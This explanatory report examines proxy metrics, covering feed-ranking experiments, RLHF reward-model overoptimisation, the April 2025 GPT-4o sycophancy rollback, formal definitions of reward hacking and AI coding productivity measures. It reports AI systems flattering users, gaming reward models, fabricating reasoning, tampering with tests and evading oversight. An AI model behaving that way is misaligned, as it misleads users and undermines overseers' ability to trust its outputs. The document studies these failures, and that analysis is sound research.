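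Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement can hide a loss to users, but their proof does not show how common this is. A defender of revealed preferences can also ask why reflective preferences should always take priority. A tired nurse who watches silly videos for an hour may be right to do so, even if she had planned to study Italian. Still, in experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, people who stayed off social media at researchers' request did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier, which makes it hard to treat time spent as a simple measure of benefit.

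Companies can use both engagement data and user surveys. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve retention. However, engagement still dominates the ranking scores.

### Experiments that changed the feed

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether turning off engagement ranking, which may promote hostile posts, reduces political polarisation. Working with Meta, the researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, but the change had no significant effect on their political polarisation over three months.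 Other experiments in the same project showed people fewer reshared posts or less content from like-minded sources, and this did not change their political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

The chronological feeds were not clearly better. People saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Ranking by time removes the pressure to provoke reactions, but also whatever the company was doing to demote unreliable posts.

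These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months without engagement ranking would calm a user's politics. They are weaker evidence about the ranking's effect on society, because participants were still reading posts by people who wrote for an audience with ranked feeds, and most had used a ranked feed for years before the experiment began.

An experiment on X suggests that this history matters. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 5,000 active American users in 2023. Some had been using the chronological feed and others the ranked one, so the experiment could test switching the ranking on as well as off. People who moved to the ranked feed became more engaged and more conservative in some of their opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider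 important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

The reason appears to be that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to a chronological feed. An experiment that only switches the ranking off would miss such an effect, so the earlier null result at Meta does not rule one out. Neither switch on X significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party, which agrees with the Meta study.

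A more targeted change to the feed did affect how people felt about the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. People's feelings toward the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer such posts, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more.

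Two points is a small shift, and ten days is too short to know whether it lasts. But Milli and colleagues report that moving the hostile posts down did not reduce likes or shares. If that holds over longer periods, X could show users fewer of the political posts they say they don't want without losing the likes and shares its ranking is designed to increase.

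## Human approval as a measure of a good answer

Companies that build chatbots also need a record of what people value, and they get much of it by asking them. A person who compares two answers and picks one has at least stated a preference, whereas a click may mean interest or annoyance. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns such choices into a reward for training a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The objective is a good answer, meaning one that is correct, useful and safe, and the proxy metric is a prediction of which answer people would approve of.

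### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns from large collections of text, after which it can write many different answers to the same question. Its developers show people pairs of these answers and record which one each person prefers. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict the choices. It gives every answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into a probability:

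P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. With a two-point lead, it is 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the quantity to maximise as

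average reward − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the original ones. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. A small λ penalises movement less, which allows more optimisation pressure.

A simpler method, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model as it is. The software generates n answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest score.

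### Two gaps

The first gap is between how good an answer is and whether raters approve of it, because raters can only judge what they notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. Similarly, a person rating a confident paragraph about tax law may be unable to tell whether it is right. Raters can also prefer answers that conflict with their own interests. For example, someone who shares a business plan may well prefer the answer that calls it brilliant. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their welfare.

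The second gap is between approval and predicted approval. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons. If the longer answer was usually better in those comparisons, the model may learn that longer is always better. Gao and his co-authors had seen tuned models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

More comparisons from the same raters can narrow the gap between the reward model and the raters' approval, but not the gap between their approval and the quality of the answer. If raters prefer flattery, a more accurate reward model will reward flattery more reliably, just as the hospital's model ranked patients badly even though it predicted spending well.

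### Choosing among three answers

Gans gives a small example of the second gap, in which a language model can write three answers to a question. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the reward model has learned to favour.

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

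The third answer is the worst but has the highest reward. Because it is rare, the reward model still looks excellent in an ordinary test. Among answers drawn at random, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88. When two different answers are drawn, the reward ranks them correctly 92% of the time.

Now suppose the software uses best-of-n. The third answer wins whenever it appears at all, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98^n. The second wins only if all n samples are the second answer, which has a probability of 0.49^n. Otherwise the first answer wins. This gives the following averages:

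| Samples (n) | Chance that the third answer wins | Expected reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Quality improves up to four samples, mainly because the first answer replaces the second. After that, few second answers are left to replace, and each extra sample mostly adds another chance of drawing the third. From 19 samples onwards, the user would be better off with a single answer picked at random. The expected reward rises throughout, so a team that watched only the reward would keep adding samples.

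Training with the KL penalty, the method Gans analyses, produces the same pattern. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ). Expected quality is 0.85 when λ is 0.02 and 0.55 when λ is 0.005, and it approaches 0.4 as λ approaches zero.

The fall depends on there being an answer that is both bad and overrated. Without the third answer, more samples could only help.

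### A measurement with a model in place of people

Real language models can write far more than three answers, so whether quality rises and then falls is an empirical question. Testing this with human raters would be expensive because each point on the curve needs many ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human raters.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the small models and checked the results with the gold model.

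The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' own scores kept rising. The researchers expressed the gold score in terms of d, the square root of KL:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes how fast optimisation raises the score at the start, and β describes how strongly it later lowers it. For best-of-n, setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score declines more gradually, and the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

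Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. Better reward models therefore allow more optimisation before the peak, but they don't eliminate it.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. KL for this method equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so the prediction extended from a KL of about 6 to about 10.

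Independent, normally distributed error would shrink the gain in quality without reversing it, so it would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. This is an interpretation, but it fits the smaller decline with larger reward models.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and above that number more data helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters started at a higher level than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

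The experiment also leaves out the first gap. It treats the gold model's score as the truth, so if the gold model gave flattering answers higher scores, a more flattering language model would count as an improvement. The small models may share more errors with the gold model than they would with people, because all the models have the same basic design. Gao and colleagues also warn against extending the curves to more capable systems, which might actively manipulate the reward model in a way that theirs could not.

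Later work found the same curve in methods that skip the reward model and tune the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to those in the dataset. The formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The judge was again a language model, so the result measures GPT-4's approval rather than quality itself.

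A developer with 50,000 comparisons would like to calculate how far to optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but produced no explicit law for its effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The first gap appeared on a large scale when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. The update rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT started to praise virtually any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

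OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update had added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

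A new reward signal can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one even when the old signal has no fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 40% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68, although the main signal's scores have not changed.

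OpenAI tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

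The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The testers were the only people in the process who judged the answers some other way.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

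OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- Staff would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- Training would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

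The first of these addresses the mistake most directly, since the testers' unease could have stopped the release. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, because the effects of bad advice have time to appear. But a person could enjoy flattery for months, and a user whose business fails may never connect the failure to a chatbot's earlier advice.

The evidence about causes comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not report a test that separated the effects of these changes from those of the thumbs signal. Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic answers before or during the update, or after the rollback. The accounts are good evidence that OpenAI trusted favourable metrics over a correct suspicion, but they do not show how much of the flattery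 came from the thumbs signal.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

It would be useful to know in advance that raising a proxy can't make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea an exact form. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as a language model's rule for choosing words. Write J for the average total reward that a policy earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

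J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ would improve the proxy but make the result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. This proxy is hackable because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the one missing room is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

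The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, and do so with a probability of 60%. It scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true objective. Another policy might clean the attic with a probability of 50% and always clean the kitchen. It scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true objective, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

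Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They call a proxy unhackable if a policy that scores higher on it never scores lower on the true reward. When the number of situations and actions is finite and every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. In the first case the proxy is as good as the true reward, and in the second the constant reward gives nothing to optimise. If only a finite list of policies is allowed, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

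The definition is strict because it requires only that a harmful switch exists, even if training would never make it. Skalse and colleagues call it conservative, and cite an earlier study that optimised deliberately flawed rewards in nine settings and found hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition, calling a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the language model before tuning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition so that such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. The reward in the three-answer example is a hackable proxy, because its correlation with the true reward is 0.88 and full optimisation lowers quality from 0.743 to 0.4. A small loss during optimisation would not be enough to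 make it hackable. This definition is closer to what a developer fears, but checking it requires knowing what full optimisation would produce.

### A fixed goal and a very capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much people would have to specify about what they want before a highly capable system could safely pursue it. They contrast a robot that acts at random, which will probably fall over and lie there, with a superintelligent robot that competently pursues a random goal, which could cause a disaster. In their model, the danger comes from competence, and a proxy must contain enough information about people's real preferences to prevent that danger.

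Their main theorem gives a minimum for this information, in bits:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the outcome it can most reliably achieve. The smaller p is, the more outcomes people have to evaluate in advance, because the agent may be unable to reach most of the good ones. D compares the lowest acceptable performance with the expected performance of an agent pursuing a random goal, and it grows as random goals become more dangerous.

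If the acceptable level is 0.5 and the figure for random goals is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so if p is one in a million, people would need to supply at least 2.3 million comparisons, which might be feasible. If p is one in a billion, they would need at least 2.3 billion. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, but Marklund and colleagues believe they are prohibitive for an advanced coding agent, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

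The theorem rests on strong assumptions. People set the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never correct it. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy. What people value is independent of what the agent can achieve. The rewards of different outcomes are also independent of one another, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. A second theorem relaxes this last assumption by allowing groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but the groups are still independent of one another. Real preferences have far more structure, which a reward model could use to learn more from each comparison.

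A more hopeful result is that, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure together do better than the best uninformed policy. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. It doesn't give developers a way to find such a combination.

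Developers often stop training early and release a model that no longer changes. Such a model may not be maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues do not settle under what conditions this makes it safe.

### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is to limit the optimization pressure, usually with a KL penalty, but the evidence for this penalty is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. *Correlated Proxies* recommends keeping the tuned policy similar to the base policy, because the proxy is known to correlate with the true reward there. A KL penalty or early stopping helps only if it limits training at the right point. In the three-answer example, a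 λ of 0.02 gave a better result than no training and a λ of 0.005 gave a worse one, but it would have been impossible to tell this from the reward alone.

Some training methods also correct for a known fault in reward models, which often favour long answers. The 2024 study of direct methods found that its length correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

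Collecting new comparisons during training is more promising because raters then see the answers that the model has recently started to write. In the example, raters would rarely see the third answer at first, but by the time it wins 87% of the time they would see it often and could mark it down. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × β × d. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which they had not tested. The method also relies on raters recognising bad answers, so it would do little to reduce flattery that they enjoy.

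*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses feedback to correct an existing proxy instead of replacing it. It proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that maximises the repaired proxy achieves at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

Some developers replace human raters with another AI model that judges the answers, or with a program that checks them against a known solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews both methods. An AI judge is cheaper than a person, but the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's biases. Flattery has no effect on a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem, but the program gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

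Wang and colleagues also argue that hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Their survey describes a progression from long or flattering answers to fabricated reasoning, and then to manipulating the judge and tampering with the tests. They cite recent evidence that a model trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can later deceive people or evade oversight in other tasks. In the 2022 experiments, the larger of two language models showed no more over-optimisation than the smaller one, but both were much too weak to reach the later stages of this progression.

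Another approach is to train less of the preference into the model. People want different things from an answer, and a single reward has to average over them. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for warmth, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. A programmer who weights accuracy at 80% and warmth at 20% would prefer the first, by 0.80 to 0.58. A mourner who weights accuracy at 30% and warmth at 70% would prefer the second, by 0.78 to 0.55. If developers train hard on the programmer's weights, the model will almost never write the answer the mourner would prefer.

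Gans proves that in such cases it is better to keep a varied model and choose among its answers once the user's priorities are known. The proof compares strongly optimised training with an ideal selector that knows those priorities and scores every answer correctly. A real selector takes time and computing power, because the software must generate several answers to show one. It also needs its own scoring model, and if that model overrates a rare bad answer, generating too many candidates will cause the same decline as in the best-of-n table.

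## Code output and AI use as measures of productivity

Many companies that buy AI coding tools judge whether the tools are worth the money by counting code or by counting how many of their programmers use AI. These counts are proxy metrics for judging a system the company has already installed, and they come from records it keeps anyway. The objective is useful software, which is several steps removed from either count.

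### The steps from AI use to useful software

A programmer asks an AI tool for code and saves each finished piece of work to the project's history as a *commit*. She then groups some commits into a *pull request* for her colleagues to review. If they approve, she merges the change into the main version of the program. The team periodically packages that version as a *release*, which customers may or may not install or find useful.

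| Step | Common metrics | How the number can rise without more value |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Active users, spending on AI | Staff use the tool for pointless tasks |
| Writing code | Lines, commits, share of code written by AI | The code becomes wordier |
| Reviewing code | Merged pull requests | Reviewers become less strict |
| Releasing software | Releases, new apps | Nobody wants the new software |
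| Using software | Downloads, ratings | People install an app and abandon it |
| Benefiting from it | Survey answers, revenue | People overestimate the benefit, or prices go up |

The metrics near the top respond within days. Those near the bottom are closer to the objective, but they can take months to change and also depend on things like marketing.

### Targets for AI use

AI use is the easiest step to count because the tools log it, and some companies now require it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that Shopify called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who had not adopted it. The paper gives no figures for how either policy affected output or how the remaining staff responded. It also cites qualitative research suggesting that a mandate can undermine itself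 if it raises expectations without giving people time to learn the tools.

An employee whose job depends on using AI could meet that requirement by having a chatbot rewrite documents that nobody reads. Even honest use can be a poor measure of output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier that looked for AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but increased code contributions by an estimated 3.6%. A company that reported the first figure as its productivity gain would overstate it about eightfold. Much of the AI-written code may be code that programmers would otherwise have written themselves in only slightly more time.

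### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

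The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. These counts include pull requests that were never merged. The company's own metric, which counts only merged pull requests and includes months when an engineer produced nothing, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method used in the laundry study. Developers adopted AI in different months, so the researchers could compare each developer's change in output with that of colleagues over the same period, including 113 who never adopted it. By their main estimate, a developer using AI at the April 2026 level produced about 1.46 times as much as they would have without it. The rest of the increase came from changes across the whole company, and the researchers cannot determine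 with this method whether AI caused those changes.

Most of the 1.46 comes from a link between accumulated use and output, which could exist partly because productive developers use AI more. When a developer adopted AI, output immediately rose by only about 12%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, estimate average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They are more confident that output rose than they are about the size of the increase.

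There is good evidence that programmers did not deliberately game the target, for example by splitting each change into several small ones. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when each developer adopted AI rather than when the company announced the target. Extra working days explain at most about a fifth of the gain in output. These findings don't show that the extra code was useful, and the pull requests may be longer partly because AI writes wordier code.

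Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%. A manager who treated AI spending as a sign of progress would have seen a large improvement, even though the tool's cost per pull request had risen more than tenfold.

He and colleagues describe their results as an "upper envelope", meaning that most companies should expect less. The company they studied was young and enthusiastic about AI, put no cap on spending and had a lot of new code. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. A bank with twenty-year-old software would probably see a smaller gain.

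### When reviewers could not keep up

The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

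Merged pull requests per developer doubled, but the number that received a written human comment hardly grew. Multiplying monthly output by the share with such a comment gives about 8 per developer before the mandate and 9 in April 2026. This estimate is rough, and a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting, but the count of merged pull requests no longer measured quite the same thing. Tracking review coverage alongside output, as He and colleagues recommend, would have revealed the change.

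The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, though the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Neither figure is a good measure of quality, because a lenient reviewer approves more changes and some faults take months to appear. The researchers conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

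### From commits to downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a person types, and for agents, which write code under a developer's supervision.

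| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The paper's headline figures are a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases. They are not quite comparable, because the commit figure includes autonomous agents and the release figure excludes them, since they cannot release software. Without agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

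Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. Suppose the output of one step is multiplied by A while people put the same effort into the next. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the output of the next step is multiplied by

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

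Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the observed 1.51. Applying the formula four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, compared with the observed 1.10. If A were infinite, the first term would vanish and the number of files would rise by 59%. Releases would still rise by only about 9%, so in this model a tool that wrote unlimited code would increase releases barely more than autocomplete did.

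The researchers call the model highly stylised, and it uses two fitted values to match only five results. It also predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than supervised agents produced, probably because agents help with later steps as well as writing code. If agents get better at those steps, the gap between commits and releases may narrow.

The design can show how output changed at each step for people who adopted AI and worked in public, but it provides little evidence about private company code. The release figures cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, so the rows of the table partly describe different people. Each release counts once, regardless of how many new features it has.

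The two studies disagree about why gains grow over time, which matters to a company choosing between training its staff and waiting for better tools. In one, He and colleagues emphasise accumulated use, but could not separate its effect from that of improvements in the models. In the other, Demirer and colleagues credit the improved models, because the gains of early Claude Code users levelled off and then rose sharply when a new model came out.

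Releases are also only a proxy, so Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores too. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the Apple, Google Play or Chrome stores, judging by ratings for Apple and downloads for the other two. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may be unable to find them among so many. The store data have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much new apps would have been used without AI.

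### The case for counting activity

Developers have good reasons to count activity. Demirer and colleagues, explaining why they use commits, point out that software has no agreed measure of productivity. Commits are discrete units of work, and GitHub records them as they happen. A team that waited for sales figures might not learn for a year whether a new tool had helped.

Counts also help companies find bottlenecks. At the company He and colleagues studied, comparing the number of pull requests with the number of reviewers showed where the shortage was. Demirer, interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, advises companies to look for tasks that take too much of people's time and to move resources to the later steps.

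A company can misjudge an AI tool if it treats one count as proof that the tool has raised productivity. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 25. With an AI tool, the team writes 40. The number of changes written rises by 100%, but the number merged rises by only 25%, because the team can still review only 25 a week. The other 15 join a queue each week, and after ten weeks 150 changes are waiting, which is six weeks of work for the reviewers. Customers may then wait longer for an urgent fix than they did before the team had the tool.

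The company in the study avoided a queue like this by letting many changes skip human review, but the delay persisted where people still reviewed closely. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, at least 114 hours at the peak and at least 73 hours in 2026.

### How fast developers feel and how fast they are

Instead of relying on counts, a company can ask developers how much time AI saves them, but their answers can be badly wrong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with data from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, the developers overestimated AI's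 effect by 40 percentage points, believing it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

The slowdown no longer holds for current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents were becoming common, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

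METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these figures. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged some people too. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR therefore treats the trial as very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

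Other methods give larger numbers. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed for tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, but METR believes the real productivity gain was substantially lower.

### Speed and value

Working faster is worth less if people spend the time they save on less important work. Suppose a researcher used to spend her 40-hour week on analysis. With AI, she finishes the analysis in 30 hours and spends the other 10 building charts that would have taken 60 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 100 hours, so she is 2.5 times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much to her project as 4 hours of analysis used to be, her week's work is worth 10% more than before.

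Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 times or more for value, and METR could check public work by two of them. It concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

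A preference for speed can also affect the AI products that developers build for other people. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 286 of 1,256 reported AI incidents as happening at work. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits, such as speed or explainability, an AI system should have for particular tasks. They then used the language model to assess from news reports whether the system had lacked a trait that workers wanted, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had had that trait.

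De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, who differed from workers mainly in preferring speed and efficiency to precision and explanation. This attribution is indirect, because the developers surveyed did not necessarily build the systems that failed, and a news report may lack the detail to show what would have prevented an incident.

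## Checking before deployment that the metric measures what is wanted

Health spending was a poor measure of medical need before any hospital used it to choose patients, so someone could have found the fault in advance. A check like this needs existing records and a better measurement for a sample of cases, but not a running system. It can be done in five steps. Suppose a supermarket chain wants productive staff and plans to rank people by how many sick days a model predicts they will take.

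### Kinds of validity

Productivity, poverty and good teaching are *constructs*, things that people care about but cannot observe directly. Measuring a construct requires assumptions about how it relates to the available records. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many harms from automated decisions come from wrong assumptions of this sort. One of their examples is Britain's Universal Credit benefit, which counted a claimant's wages over a rolling month. A worker who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. The wage figures were correct, but the system wrongly assumed that each month contained one payday.

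*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) lists with short definitions. Four of them are especially useful for checking a label:

- *Content validity* means that the measurement covers every relevant part of the concept. Sick days lack it because they leave out how much people do on the days they work.
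- *Convergent validity* means that the measurement agrees with other measurements of the same concept. The chain could compare sick days with records of output.
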